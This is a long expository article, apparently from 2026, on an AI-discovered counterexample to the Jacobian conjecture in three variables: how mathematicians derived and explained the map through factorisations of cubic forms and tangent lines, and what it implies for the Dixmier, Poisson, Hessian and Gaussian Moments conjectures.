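He begins with the fact that if a map has a polynomial inverse, none of its outputs can be a product of two nonconstant polynomials. A Keller map with an output that factors this way is therefore a counterexample. Stefan Maubach, a former student, pointed out to him on the phone that the third output of Alpöge's map factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z).

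This reminded van den Essen of the polynomial x + x²y, which factors as x(1 + xy). Its two partial derivatives are never zero at the same point, which is necessary for any output of a Keller map. But it can't be part of a counterexample in two dimensions. Arne Magnus proved in 1955 that a Keller map of the plane has an inverse if one of its outputs has prime degree, and this polynomial has degree 3. Van den Essen therefore added a variable and took

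F₃ = x + x²y + x³z

as the third output. He also considered adding xz or x²z instead of x³z. With xz, the partial derivatives do vanish together somewhere, and with x²z, a change of coordinates turns the polynomial back into x + x²y.

For the other two outputs, he chose F₁ = a + bz and F₂ = c + dz, where a, b, c and d are polynomials in x and y. The Jacobian determinant then has a part with z², a part with z and a part without z. The first two must be zero and the third must be a nonzero constant.

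The z² part vanishes if b = u³ and d = xu² for some polynomial u in x and y. Van den Essen found this pattern by solving the equation for polynomials of low degree in x and then noticing that the solution worked more generally. The z part then requires u to equal a constant plus a multiple of x, provided that x doesn't divide u. He took the simplest version that involves y, which is u = 1 + λxy for an unknown number λ. The same equation suggests the form of the remaining pieces, so that

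F₁ = u³z + y²p(u)

F₂ = xu²z + yq(u)

where p and q are polynomials of degree at most two in u, and p has no constant term. This leaves only six unknown numbers, namely λ, two coefficients of p and three of q, against 239 for an unrestricted search.

The z part gives three equations that express the coefficients of q in terms of the others. Van den Essen then imposed a few of the conditions that make the last part of the determinant constant. These conditions fix p in terms of λ and lead to 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, whose only solution is λ = −2/3. With these values the whole determinant is −1/9. Since F₃ factors, the map is a counterexample. It is Alpöge's map with the variables and outputs multiplied by constants.

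Van den Essen already had the answer when he began his derivation, so the fact that it is easy to follow doesn't show that somebody should have found the map decades ago. He took the idea of a third output that factors, and the general shape of that output, from Alpöge's formula. At several later steps he chose the simplest option without proof that it would lead anywhere. A mathematician who tried the same thing in 2025 would not have known whether the equations for six unknowns had a solution. Most searches of this kind end with equations that contradict each other.

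Van den Essen's expectations show how this can discourage people. When he first thought of extending x + x²y to a Keller map in three dimensions, he assumed it was too much to hope for. He later noticed that replacing y by y − xz in his finished map turns the third output into x + x²y, so the extension was possible after all.

We can't tell from the formula how Fable found the map, because several routes lead to it. Codex's route through cubic polynomials does, and so does the two-step construction in the hints. Fable could also plausibly have set up a restricted family of maps, solved the equations, and moved on to another family when that failed. This would fit the modest mathematics that van den Essen needed. A model can run such a search with much less effort than a week of a specialist's work, which might give it an advantage that has little to do with deep insight.

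### What a record of the session would settle

The evidence is consistent with Fable having done either a large or a small share of the work. Alpöge may have typed a single sentence asking about the conjecture and received the formula in return. Lou's run makes this easier to believe. Alpöge may instead have supplied a family of candidate maps from his own experience and left the model to solve the equations, which van den Essen's derivation shows could have been quite a small task. In either case, it seems that nobody had the map before the model worked on the problem, so Fable's contribution was essential even if it was not the whole discovery.

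Alpöge could settle most of this by publishing his messages to the model in order, along with the failed attempts. They would show who proposed three dimensions, whether Vitushkin's name came up, and how often a person had to correct the model's course. Anthropic does not show the raw reasoning trace to ordinary users, as SonOfLilit found with the successful run, though a reply to j2kun suggested that an employee such as Alpöge could probably obtain it.

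There is already fairly good evidence that the map combines old parts in a new way, as a good deal of human mathematics does. Gao calls the mechanism behind it "strikingly classical". In Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt*, a summary of a video interview, the mathematician Daniel Litt describes a simple construction that people had overlooked for nearly two centuries, inside one of the most studied objects in algebraic geometry. We don't know whether the model put the parts together itself or had learned from a text that nearly did so.

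The reasoning trace would help show whether the model recalled the map or built it, but might not settle the question, because a model can use something it learned in training without naming the source. Anthropic could also search the training data for the map, for versions of it with rescaled variables, and for polynomials such as x + x²y + x³z. If the map is there, the model probably recalled it. Finding only Vitushkin's papers and the classical geometry would support the view that the model built something new from them.

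Neither the messages nor the training data would show how reliably the model can find a counterexample. Success on the first attempt would be much more impressive than one success in ten thousand, and Alpöge's post is compatible with both. A new experiment could partly make up for the missing record. Fable 5's parameters date from before the discovery, so Anthropic, or outside users while the model remains available, can still run it many times without web access and count how often it finds a counterexample. The prompt would have to ask whether the conjecture is true without suggesting the answer, and the test should include other conjectures whose status is unknown, so that the choice of questions doesn't hint at the answer either.

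## How mathematicians explained the counterexample

The calculations that confirm Alpöge's map show that all 679 non-constant coefficients of its determinant vanish, but not why they vanish or why such a map exists. Within two days of the announcement, Mathew complained to Roytburg that with current AI models in pure mathematics, you get the "how" without the "why".

Buzzard told her that an understanding of the result was missing. He counts a result as understood once you can "make it fit in your brain", meaning you can work it out again from its central idea. For example, he can reject the claim that 131 times 137 is four million without a calculator, because the product of two odd numbers is always odd.

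People who had only Alpöge's formula could not pass this test. They could copy or memorise the map, but they lacked an underlying idea from which to rebuild it. Within days, mathematicians had found one. They used the fact that a typical cubic polynomial splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, which Codex had also used.

### Three ways to factor a cubic

Tao set out this idea on 21 July in a "digestion", his word for reworking a known result until people can see why it is true. He used little algebraic geometry and tried to keep "miracles" to a minimum.

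He works with polynomials in two variables whose terms all have the same degree, which mathematicians call forms. (He names the variables z and w, but s and t avoid a clash with the map's third input.) A linear form is L = as + bt, and a quadratic form is Q = cs² + dst + et². Their product is the cubic form

LQ = ac s³ + (ad + bc) s²t + (ae + bd) st² + be t³.

Multiplying L by Q therefore turns the five numbers a, b, c, d and e into the four coefficients of a cubic. A typical cubic splits into L and Q in three ways, just as 30 can be written as 2 × 15, 3 × 10 or 5 × 6.

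We can also move constants between the factors, since doubling L and halving Q leaves LQ unchanged. To get a three-to-one map, we need a rule that fixes one scale for each factorisation.

Tao's rule keeps only the pairs L and Q whose resultant, a²e − abd + b²c, is 1. The resultant is the value of Q at s = b and t = −a, where L is zero, so it is zero exactly when L and Q have a root in common. (A root of a form is a ratio of s to t at which the form is zero. The form t has its root "at infinity", where t is 0 and s is not.) Multiplying L by a number λ and dividing Q by λ multiplies the resultant by λ, so if L and Q have no common root, exactly one λ makes the resultant 1. A typical cubic then comes from exactly three of the pairs that Tao keeps.

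### Why nearby pairs have different products

The same rule makes the map injective near every point. If L and Q change slightly from a pair with resultant 1, the three roots of their product move only slightly. Since the root of L started some distance from both roots of Q, we can still tell from the product alone which root belongs to L. This determines L and Q up to scale, and the resultant fixes the scale. Two different pairs close to the original therefore can't have the same product. The argument works even if Q has a double root, because both copies belong to Q.

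This replaces the long determinant calculation. If a complex polynomial map with equally many inputs and outputs is injective near a point, its Jacobian determinant is nonzero there. A polynomial that is never zero on complex space must be constant, which explains why all 679 coefficients vanish when each had looked like a separate coincidence. The first step can fail for real maps. For example, x³ is injective on the real numbers, though its derivative is zero at 0. Over the complex numbers, x³ is not injective near 0, because it takes every nonzero value three times, including at points close to 0.

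### Cutting down to three dimensions

The pairs with resultant 1 and the cubics each form a four-dimensional space. The map from pairs to cubics isn't yet a counterexample, because the Jacobian conjecture is about maps from ordinary space to itself, and Tao notes that the space of pairs is not equivalent to ordinary four-dimensional space.

He gets around this by keeping only the cubics in which the coefficient of s²t is 1. The other three coefficients can be anything, so these cubics form an ordinary three-dimensional space. The pairs that produce them are the solutions of two equations:

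a²e − abd + b²c = 1

ad + bc = 1

A typical cubic in this slice still comes from three pairs, and nearby pairs still have different products. The remaining step is to show that three numbers can label each solution, with polynomial formulas for converting the numbers to the solution and back.

If a is not 0, the second equation gives d = (1 − bc)/a, and substituting this into the first gives e = (1 + b − 2b²c)/a². For each nonzero value of a, we can choose b and c freely, so the solutions form a plane. If a is 0, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must both be 1. Then d and e can be anything, and the solutions again form a plane. The full solution set therefore consists of one plane for each value of a.

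The planes still need a single set of coordinates that works at a = 0, where the formulas for d and e divide by zero. Since b is 1 on that plane, we can write b = 1 + ay for a new coordinate y. The formula for e then makes sense at a = 0 only if 1 + b − 2b²c is a multiple of a², which forces c to equal 1 − 3ay/2 plus some multiple of a². If we write that multiple as −a²z/2 and rename a as x, the five numbers become:

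a = x

b = 1 + xy

c = 1 − 3xy/2 − x²z/2

d = (y + 3xy² + xz(1 + xy))/2

e = (1 + xy)²z + y²(4 + 3xy)

No divisions by x remain. The formulas in the other direction are also polynomials: x = a, y = 2bd − ae and z = 9e − 4d² − 2ce − 12bd² − 6bce. The solution set is therefore isomorphic to ordinary three-dimensional space.

The letters x, y and z are the inputs of Alpöge's map. His outputs are the three free coefficients of the cubic, two of them doubled:

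f₁ = be

f₂ = 2(ae + bd)

f₃ = 2ac

This also explains why the third output is a product of two polynomials, the clue that van den Essen used in his elementary derivation of the map. The coefficient of s³ in LQ is always a times c. The first output factors for the same reason, as b times e.

*Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps*, a paper from November, condenses the construction into a sentence. As *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) puts it, each input is a cubic form with one simple root marked, and the map forgets the mark. (A simple root is one that the cubic doesn't repeat.)

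### The three colliding points

The three points that Alpöge listed all land on (−1/4, 0, 0). The coefficient of t³ in the corresponding cubic is −1/4, the coefficient of s²t is 1, and the other two are 0. The cubic is

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2).

Substituting each of Alpöge's points into the formulas for a, b, c, d and e gives one way of taking a linear factor out of it:

| Input (x, y, z) | L | Q | Resultant, a²e − abd + b²c |
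|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | t(s + t/2) | 1/2 + 1/2 + 0 = 1 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −(s + t/2) | −t(s − t/2) | 1/2 + 1/2 + 0 = 1 |

The minus signs in the last row set the scale. Without them the product would be the same, but the resultant would be −1.

We can now try Buzzard's test by producing a collision that Alpöge didn't list. Any cubic with three different roots will do if its s²t coefficient is 1. One example is

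½(s − t)(s + t)(s + 2t) = s³/2 + s²t − st²/2 − t³,

which corresponds to the output (−1, −1, 1). Take L = s − t, so that Q = ½(s + t)(s + 2t). The resultant is the value of Q at s = −1 and t = −1, which is 3. Dividing L by 3 and multiplying Q by 3 brings it down to 1. Then a = 1/3, b = −1/3 and c = 3/2. Since x is a, and b is 1 + xy, this gives x = 1/3 and y = −4, and the formula for c gives z = 27.

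Starting from s + t instead gives (−1, 2, 9), and s + 2t gives (2/3, 1/2, −9/8). Substituting the three points into Alpöge's original formula confirms that it maps them all to (−1, −1, 1). Someone who remembers the factoring idea and the two conditions can rebuild the map and find as many collisions as they like.

### Where the missing inputs go

A cubic with a repeated root has fewer than three factorisations of this kind, so some inputs have to disappear as two roots come together. They can't merge, because the map is injective near every point. The cubics

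s²t − ε²t³ = t(s − εt)(s + εt)

show what happens to them. For a nonzero number ε, the output is (−ε², 0, 0), and its three inputs are (0, 0, −ε²), (1/(2ε), −3ε, 26ε²) and (−1/(2ε), 3ε, 26ε²). Alpöge's points are the case ε = 1/2. At ε = 1/20, the last two inputs have x equal to 10 and −10, and at ε = 1/200 they have x equal to 100 and −100. As the two roots approach each other, these inputs move off to infinity in opposite directions. When ε reaches 0, the only input left is the origin.

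In general, a cubic with a double root comes from one input, because it has only one simple root. A perfect cube has no simple root to mark, so the map never reaches it. For example, (s + t/3)³ expands to s³ + s²t + st²/3 + t³/27, so no input gives the output (1/27, 2/3, 2). Gao proves that every output comes from three inputs, one or none.

The conjecture failed because of this escape to infinity, which Gao calls "a loophole the Jacobian hypothesis never excluded". Kraus's 1884 argument also broke down at infinity, but it concerned two dimensions, where nobody knows whether a Keller map's inputs can escape this way.

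### Tangent lines to a curve

David Speyer found a more visual explanation, which uses tangent lines. Gao dates it to 23 July, while van Dobben de Bruyn cites a blog post by Speyer from 20 July, so Speyer probably wrote about the map more than once. A parabola has two tangent lines through any point outside it. The curve behind Alpöge's map has three through a typical point, if we allow complex coordinates.

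In Gao's presentation, the curve consists of the points (4v − 3v², v² − v³) as v varies. It has degree three and a sharp point, or cusp, at (4/3, 4/27). The tangent line at v has slope v/2, so we can reach any point on it by adding a multiple of (2, v). A tangent line and a position k along it therefore determine the point

(4v − 3v² + 2k, v² − v³ + kv).

We can't recover which tangent line we used from the point alone. The point (X, Y) lies on the tangent line at v exactly when v³ − 2v² + Xv − 2Y = 0, and this equation usually has three solutions.

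The collision at (−1, −1, 1) is a convenient example. When the third output is 1, X is the second output and Y is the first, so (X, Y) is (−1, −1). The equation becomes v³ − 2v² − v + 2 = 0, with solutions 1, 2 and −1. The three tangent lines touch the curve at (1, 0), (−4, −4) and (−7, 2), have slopes 1/2, 1 and −1/2, and all pass through (−1, −1). They correspond to the inputs with x equal to −1, 2/3 and 1/3.

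This is the factoring picture in other coordinates, since choosing a tangent line through a point is the same as choosing a linear factor of a cubic. When the third output is not 0, the solutions for v are the roots of Tao's cubic multiplied by the negative of that output.

The map that takes (k, v) to a point of the plane has Jacobian determinant 2k, so it isn't a Keller map. The determinant vanishes when k = 0, where the line touches the curve and two tangent lines merge into one. Alpöge's map uses a third variable to cancel the factor of k. It sets k = 2 − 3xy − x²z and v = k(1 + xy). One output is kx, and the other two are the coordinates of the point in the plane, divided by (kx)² and kx respectively.

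The determinants then cancel much as they did in the two-step version of the map. The substitutions for k and v contribute a factor of x³k, moving along the tangent line contributes 2k² (with kx as an extra output), and the divisions contribute 1/(kx)³. The product is 2, or −2 with the outputs in Alpöge's order. Most curves don't work because the divisions would leave a remainder. The division by k also sends the troublesome inputs to infinity. At points where two tangent lines would have merged, k = 0, so no finite value of x can keep the output kx away from 0.

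Tao's account makes it easier to see why the determinant has to be constant. Speyer's gives a better idea of how to look for similar maps, since one can start from a different curve. Gao's further counterexamples extend Speyer's approach to more dimensions.

### What Tao still called a miracle

Tao's construction depends on fixing the coefficient of s²t, though the reason for that choice isn't obvious. If we fix the coefficient of s³ instead, it fails. That coefficient is ac, so the second equation becomes ac = 1, and a can never be 0. But a is not constant on the solution set, and every nonconstant polynomial on ordinary complex space is zero somewhere, so the solutions can't form an ordinary three-dimensional complex space.

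We could fix any combination of the four coefficients, such as the sum of the coefficients of s²t and st². Tao shows that there are only three essentially different choices, because a change of the variables s and t turns any other choice into one of them. To tell which kind we have, we can apply the combination to the cube (αs + βt)³ and look at the roots of the resulting cubic in α and β. The coefficient of s³ gives α³, which has a triple root. The coefficient of s²t gives 3α²β, which has a double root. The sum of the coefficients of s²t and st² gives 3αβ(α + β), which has three different roots.

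Only the choice with a double root works. Tao checked this with coordinates but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. What he called the key miracle occurs on the plane a = 0. There, the equations b²c = 1 and bc = 1 have only one solution, although a cubic and a quadratic equation in two unknowns can have as many as six. If there were more solutions, that level of the stack would contain several planes, and the stack would not be ordinary space.

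### A reason without coordinates

Andy Jiang, a postdoctoral researcher at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, had identified the right choice in geometric terms on 20 July, the day before Tao's post. He ignored the scale of the forms and kept only their roots. A cubic form then becomes an unordered set of three points, which may coincide, on a line that includes a point at infinity. An input to the map is one marked point and an unordered pair of points.

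The sets of three points form a three-dimensional projective space, which is ordinary space with extra points at infinity. The sets in which all three points coincide are the perfect cubes, and they form a curve in this space. A plane meets the curve three times, counting repeated contacts. It can cross the curve at three different points, touch it at one point and cross it at another, or have all three contacts at a single point. These three cases are Tao's three choices. Geometers call a plane of the last kind osculating. Jiang's condition is that the plane is tangent to the curve but not osculating.

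Removing the plane from the projective space always leaves ordinary three-dimensional space, which is the space of outputs. On the input side, we have to remove both the inputs whose marked point coincides with one of the other two and the inputs that map to the removed plane. It is much harder to see why this also leaves ordinary three-dimensional space.

In August, van Dobben de Bruyn proved a general theorem that answers this. For a fixed marked point, the possible pairs form a projective plane, and each of the two removed sets usually meets it in a line. Removing one line from a projective plane leaves an ordinary plane, but removing two different lines does not. The two lines coincide exactly when the removed plane is tangent, but not osculating, to the curve at the marked point. This happens for one marked point if the removed plane is of the kind Jiang described, and for none if it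 is of either other kind.

Counting points shows why once is the right number. In arithmetic modulo a prime p there are only p numbers, so ordinary three-dimensional space has p³ points. The line of marked points has p + 1, including the one at infinity. A projective plane keeps p² points if we remove one line and p² − p if we remove two. For the tangent plane, one marked point contributes p² and the other p contribute p² − p each, and the total is exactly p³. The same method gives the other totals:

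| Coefficient fixed at 1 | How the removed plane meets the curve | Inputs left, modulo p |
|---|---|---|
| s²t | Touches it at one point, crosses it at another | p³ |
| s²t plus st² | Crosses it at three points | p³ − p |
| s³ | Has all three contacts at one point | p³ − p² |

If either of the last two spaces were equivalent to ordinary space, its count would be p³ for infinitely many primes, so neither is. Van Dobben de Bruyn uses a more general form of this count to rule out the plane that crosses the curve at three points. He rules out the osculating plane because the inputs that land on it form two separate surfaces. That makes three removed surfaces in all, and ordinary space can be left over only if there are exactly two. He points out that many of the online explanations skipped this half of the problem, and that some showed only that one particular plane works.

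A matching count does not prove that the remaining space is ordinary. Van Dobben de Bruyn says the more surprising part is that his conditions are sufficient. To prove this, he reduces the question to surfaces, then repeatedly replaces a point of the surface with a curve and shrinks other curves to points until what remains is recognisably a plane. His theorem covers spaces of any dimension from two up that have the same layered structure, with a projective space attached to each point of a line. Only an appendix of the paper is about the Jacobian conjecture.

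This explains most of what Tao called a miracle. The equations b²c = 1 and bc = 1 have a single solution because the removed plane touches the curve once, and a general criterion replaces a lucky calculation.

### Who explained it, and with what help

Van Dobben de Bruyn lists geometric accounts by Jiang, Speyer, Tao, Daniel Litt and J. Levinson, all from 22 July or earlier. By 24 July he had added two blog posts and an expository paper of his own. The accounts differ more in language than in substance.

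Some of these mathematicians used AI and others did not. Jiang credited his description to "GPT". Tao said his post digested an explanation already posted on X, apparently Jiang's. He also said he had discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. Gao says that the main idea and framework of his paper are his own, that Claude Fable 5 assisted with the proofs and the writing, and that Codex helped check and revise the work. Van Dobben de Bruyn says he used no AI for his theorem or the posts that led to it.

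The first statement of the geometric reason for the counterexample may well have come from a model, since Jiang's post is among the earliest accounts. But the post is short and relies on ramified covers and osculating planes, so on its own it would have satisfied only specialists. Tao turned the idea into an argument that a patient undergraduate could follow, and van Dobben de Bruyn found the general fact behind it.

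In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen describe modern AI tools as black boxes and try to explain the formula themselves. They start from the scaling symmetry and assume that z never appears to a power higher than one, and that a term of highest degree in each output is x³z times a power of y. These conditions allow exactly the 16 terms in Alpöge's map. They leave the coefficients as an open problem, although Tao and Speyer had explained them in July. Their conditions therefore can't explain why the determinant is constant, since almost any other choice of coefficients would make it vary. They also state that the conjecture holds in two dimensions, which is still unproved.

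Roytburg's article, published shortly after noon New York time on 21 July, describes AI as "reaching places where the human mind can't follow". Jiang had posted his explanation the day before, and Tao published his about five hours after the article. In this case the description was accurate for about a day. The map came from the factoring of cubics and the tangents of a plane curve, which geometers have studied for centuries, so specialists recognised them quickly once they had a formula to examine. The description could have stayed accurate for much longer if the map had depended on an unfamiliar structure.

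Mathew was right about Alpöge's post, which gave a formula without explaining why it worked. People and AI models later worked out an explanation from the formula, but it doesn't show how Fable found the map.

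## What other mathematics followed from it

On 20 July, the day after the announcement, Daniel Litt called the disproof "plausibly not generative", meaning that it might settle the Jacobian conjecture and lead to little else. The counterexample also refutes every statement already proved to imply the conjecture, but these refutations require no new ideas, so they don't count against his view. A better test is whether people have used the map, or the geometry behind it, to find things they couldn't find before.

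### The Dixmier conjecture

The disproof covers every dimension from three up. It also disproves other statements, the best known of which is the Dixmier conjecture about differential operators.

The nth Weyl algebra contains every operation on functions of n variables that we can build from multiplying by a variable and differentiating with respect to one. The order matters, since multiplying a function g by x and then differentiating gives g + xg′, while differentiating first and then multiplying gives xg′, so the results differ by g. The Dixmier conjecture is that if we replace the 2n basic operations with other members of the algebra and all relations of this kind still hold, then we can undo the replacement.

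For each n, the Dixmier conjecture implies the Jacobian conjecture in n variables. Kanel-Belov and Fedorov (2026) give the proof for n = 2 in *The generalized Dixmier conjecture and the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture*, and the same argument works for larger n. Given a Keller map, the proof replaces multiplication by each variable with multiplication by the corresponding output, and each derivative with the rate of change as that output varies and the others stay fixed. Finding these rates requires inverting the Jacobian matrix and so dividing by its determinant. Because the determinant is constant, the new operators have polynomial coefficients and so belong to the Weyl algebra.

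If the Dixmier conjecture were true, we could undo this replacement, and every input of the map would be a polynomial in its outputs. But Alpöge's map sends three points, with x = 0, 1 and −1, to the same outputs, so x can't be a polynomial in the outputs. The Dixmier conjecture is therefore false for every n ≥ 3.

The known implication in the other direction doubles the number of variables. Alexei Belov-Kanel and Maxim Kontsevich proved in *The Jacobian Conjecture is stably equivalent to the Dixmier Conjecture* (2007) that the Jacobian conjecture in 2n variables implies the Dixmier conjecture for n. The failure of the Jacobian conjecture in four variables therefore removes one way of proving the Dixmier conjecture for n = 2, but does not disprove it. According to Kanel-Belov and Fedorov, nobody has announced a counterexample for n = 2. Alexander Zheglov has posted a proof for n = 1, but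 they write that they have not been able to understand it fully.

### Poisson brackets and Hessians

The Poisson conjecture is a counterpart of Dixmier's in classical mechanics, where each position variable x is paired with a momentum p. The Poisson bracket of two functions f and g of these variables is (∂f/∂p)(∂g/∂x) − (∂f/∂x)(∂g/∂p), summed over the pairs. The conjecture is that every polynomial map that preserves the brackets among all the positions and momenta has a polynomial inverse.

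With one pair of variables, the Poisson conjecture is the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture. With three pairs, Alpöge's map gives a counterexample immediately, because we can treat its inputs as positions and use a standard formula to find how the momenta have to change. The case of two pairs needed more work. *An Explicit Counterexample to the Rank-Two Poisson Conjecture* (Long, 2026), dated 21 July, settled it by adding a fourth variable to Alpöge's map and then a correction that gives the brackets their required values.

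The correction is complicated. One of the four outputs has 139 terms and degree 23. Another is only x(2 − 3xq), where q is the second position variable. This output factors, which is enough to show that the map has no inverse, as in van den Essen's derivation.

Kanel-Belov and Fedorov then used Long's map to disprove a conjecture Kontsevich made in 2009. He had conjectured that certain geometric shapes each correspond to exactly one system of linear differential equations, where one tests the correspondence by reducing the equations modulo large primes. The graph of Long's map, meaning the set of its inputs paired with their outputs, is one of these shapes, but they proved that no system corresponds to it. They also proved that the map can't be lifted to the second Weyl algebra in the way one might hope, which blocks an obvious route to a Dixmier counterexample for n = 2.

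This is probably the best evidence against Litt's remark, since neither step follows from an implication that people knew before July. But it is weaker than it looks, because the same paper contains a simpler counterexample to Kontsevich's conjecture, a plane in four-dimensional space, which has a short formula and does not use Long's map. The authors disclose that ChatGPT helped them develop and draft arguments and examples, search the literature and edit the text.

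The Hessian conjecture gives a smaller example of the same pattern. It is the Jacobian conjecture for maps whose outputs are the partial derivatives of a single polynomial. To get a counterexample in six variables, we can multiply Alpöge's three outputs by new variables u, v and w and add the products:

h = uf₁ + vf₂ + wf₃

The derivatives of h with respect to u, v and w are the outputs of Alpöge's map. Its derivatives with respect to x, y and z are all 0 when u, v and w are 0, so the three colliding points still collide. The determinant is −4, which is minus the square of the original one. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) removes one of the six variables but raises the degree from 8 to 14. AI assisted with that step, and a reader can check the result by hand.

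### The Gaussian Moments Conjecture

The Gaussian Moments Conjecture concerns polynomials in n independent random numbers drawn from the standard bell curve. Let P be such a polynomial, with complex coefficients, and suppose that the average of every positive power of P is zero. The conjecture is that for any polynomial Q in the same numbers, the average of QPᵐ is zero once m is large enough. Harm Derksen, van den Essen and Wenhua Zhao introduced it because they could prove that if it holds for every n, so does the Jacobian conjecture.

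Alpöge's map therefore showed that the Gaussian conjecture fails for some n, but did not identify n or the polynomials. Long (2026), in *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture*, worked through the known argument step by step. Reducing Alpöge's map to degree three takes at most 18 steps, each adding two variables, bringing the total to at most 39. Making all the nonlinear terms exactly cubic raises this to 79, and passing to random numbers doubles it to 158. The argument still doesn't produce an explicit P and Q.

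Two AI models did much better on 20 July. Long told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro about the disproof and asked whether the Gaussian conjecture might also have a small counterexample. The model found one in four variables without further human intervention. Long then showed this counterexample to Claude Fable 5, which found one in three variables and checked the algebra.

To write down the three-variable example, call the random numbers X₁, X₂ and T, and let Z = (X₁ + iX₂)/√2 and W = (X₁ − iX₂)/√2. Then

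P = (1 + Z)(W − (2 + Z)T²/2) = W + WZ − T² − 3ZT²/2 − Z²T²/2

and Q = Z. A product of powers of W and Z averages to zero unless the two powers are equal, and WᵃZᵃ averages to a!. The averages of T² and T⁴ are 1 and 3. In P, only WZ and −T² have nonzero averages, and these are 1 and −1, so they cancel. For P², the surviving contributions are 2, 3, −2 and −3, which cancel too. But QP contains the term WZ, whose average is 1, and nothing cancels it. Long proves that the pattern continues: the average of Pᵐ is always zero, and the average of QPᵐ is m!, which is never zero.

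The conjecture is therefore false for every n from three up. It is true for n = 1 and open for n = 2.

Long states that neither example uses any coordinate, term or algebraic feature of Alpöge's map. The disproof helped by showing that counterexamples to the Gaussian conjecture existed in some dimension. Before 19 July, the conjecture might have been true, so a search for small counterexamples could have been a waste of time. Afterwards, one prompt was enough to find a small one. Long's work also ended a line of research, because the Gaussian conjecture had attracted attention mainly as a possible way to prove the Jacobian conjecture.

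### More counterexamples

The most direct use of the map has been to construct similar ones. For every whole number d ≥ 3, Gallagher's construction of 20 July gives a Keller map in three variables that sends d inputs to a typical output. Alpöge's map is the case d = 3. Adding unused coordinates extends the family to higher dimensions, so every dimension above two has counterexamples with as many inputs per output as we like. Gao acknowledges that his own existence statement incorporates Gallagher's construction.

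Gao's main contribution is a way to look for examples that are not just lower-dimensional maps with coordinates added. He replaces the plane curve behind Alpöge's map with a surface or its higher-dimensional equivalent, then solves equations to make the outputs polynomials. He found two maps in four variables, which send 5 and 10 inputs to a typical output, and two in five variables, which send 6 and 12. He proves that three of them cannot be reduced to lower-dimensional maps by any polynomial change of coordinates. The fourth, with 6 inputs, can be reduced to a four-variable map. Codex helped Gao with these last two results.

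Such proofs matter because a formula that looks new can be a known one in another form. For example, Enrich Lucas and Planas-Vilanova (2026), in *Around the base ideal and the base locus of a Keller map*, describe van den Essen's map as a new counterexample, but van den Essen gives the rescaling that produces it from Alpöge's map.

Mathematicians can also now ask how common counterexamples are among Keller maps. *On mappings with Jacobian one* (2026) considers the space of all maps up to a given degree whose Jacobian determinant is 1. This space splits into finitely many pieces, and on each piece either every map has an inverse or almost every map is a counterexample. Alpöge's map, rescaled to have determinant 1, lies on a piece for degree 7, so almost every map on that piece is a counterexample. If there were only one piece, almost every Keller map in three variables of degree at most 7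 would be a counterexample, but the theorem doesn't determine how many pieces there are.

Other work has used the map to test beliefs about Keller maps in general. In 2019 Cleto Miranda-Neto studied the inputs that a Keller map sends to the origin. He allowed for the possibility that the map's outputs together generate every polynomial, but wrote that "we do not believe it to be possible". Over the complex numbers, such a map never reaches the origin. Enrich Lucas and Planas-Vilanova show that such maps exist. Alpöge's map never produces the output (1/27, 2/3, 2), so subtracting these three numbers from its outputs gives a Keller map that never reaches the origin.

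### The two-dimensional case and other survivors

The two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture is still open. Enrich Lucas and Planas-Vilanova describe it as open in a paper dated 24 November. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* and a paper by Gao, both from the same month, also describe it as open.

| Conjecture | False for | Not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian, n variables | n ≥ 3 | n = 2 |
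| Dixmier, nth Weyl algebra | n ≥ 3 | n = 2; Zheglov has posted a proof for n = 1 |
| Poisson, n pairs of variables | n ≥ 2 | n = 1 |
| Gaussian Moments, n variables | n ≥ 3 | n = 2 |

Several of the open cases depend on one another. A proof of the Dixmier conjecture for n = 2 would prove the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, which would prove the Dixmier conjecture for n = 1. Kanel-Belov and Fedorov strengthen the second implication by showing that the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture also implies a version of Dixmier's conjecture for two-by-two matrices of operators, and they prove the converse under an extra assumption.

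Alpöge's map gives little help in two dimensions, because Orevkov had already ruled out three-to-one examples there. Any two-dimensional counterexample must also have degree at least 108, compared with 7 for Alpöge's map. Jorge Guccione and colleagues established this bound in 2022, slightly improving Moh's.

Peretz (2026), in *Some arithmetical aspects of the two dimensional Jacobian Conjecture*, adds a restriction on two-dimensional counterexamples with whole-number coefficients and determinant 1. A counterexample in any dimension must have paths that run off to infinity while the outputs approach a finite limit. Peretz proves that, in the case he considers, such a path can pass through only finitely many points with whole-number coordinates. The outputs at those points are also whole numbers, so far enough along the path they must equal the limit. A Keller map sends only finitely many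 inputs to any one output, so the path can contain only finitely many of these points. The result narrows the possibilities for a counterexample but does not make one seem much less likely.

A September paper by Borisov, Gabber and Vasiu, *On endomorphisms of affine spaces and the Jacobian problem*, takes a broader approach. They study étale endomorphisms, which over the complex numbers are the same as Keller maps, and prove the Jacobian conjecture for maps built in two steps. The first step places the space inside a space with one more dimension, in a way that is close to one-to-one in a technical sense, and the second drops a coordinate. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) praised this as a solid positive result and said they would trust the paper over an AI-generated one of the same length.

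Much of the September paper is about arithmetic modulo a prime p, where the obvious version of the conjecture is false even in one variable. The derivative of x − xᵖ is 1 − pxᵖ⁻¹, which equals 1 modulo p, but x − xᵖ equals 0 modulo p for every whole number x. A more careful version excludes such examples by requiring that p not divide the number of inputs that lead to a typical output. Borisov and colleagues refute such a version in two dimensions. Their maps exist only modulo p, so they don't disprove the conjecture over the complex numbers. Mathematicians were studying these questions well before July, so the paper is not clear evidence that Alpöge's result prompted new work.

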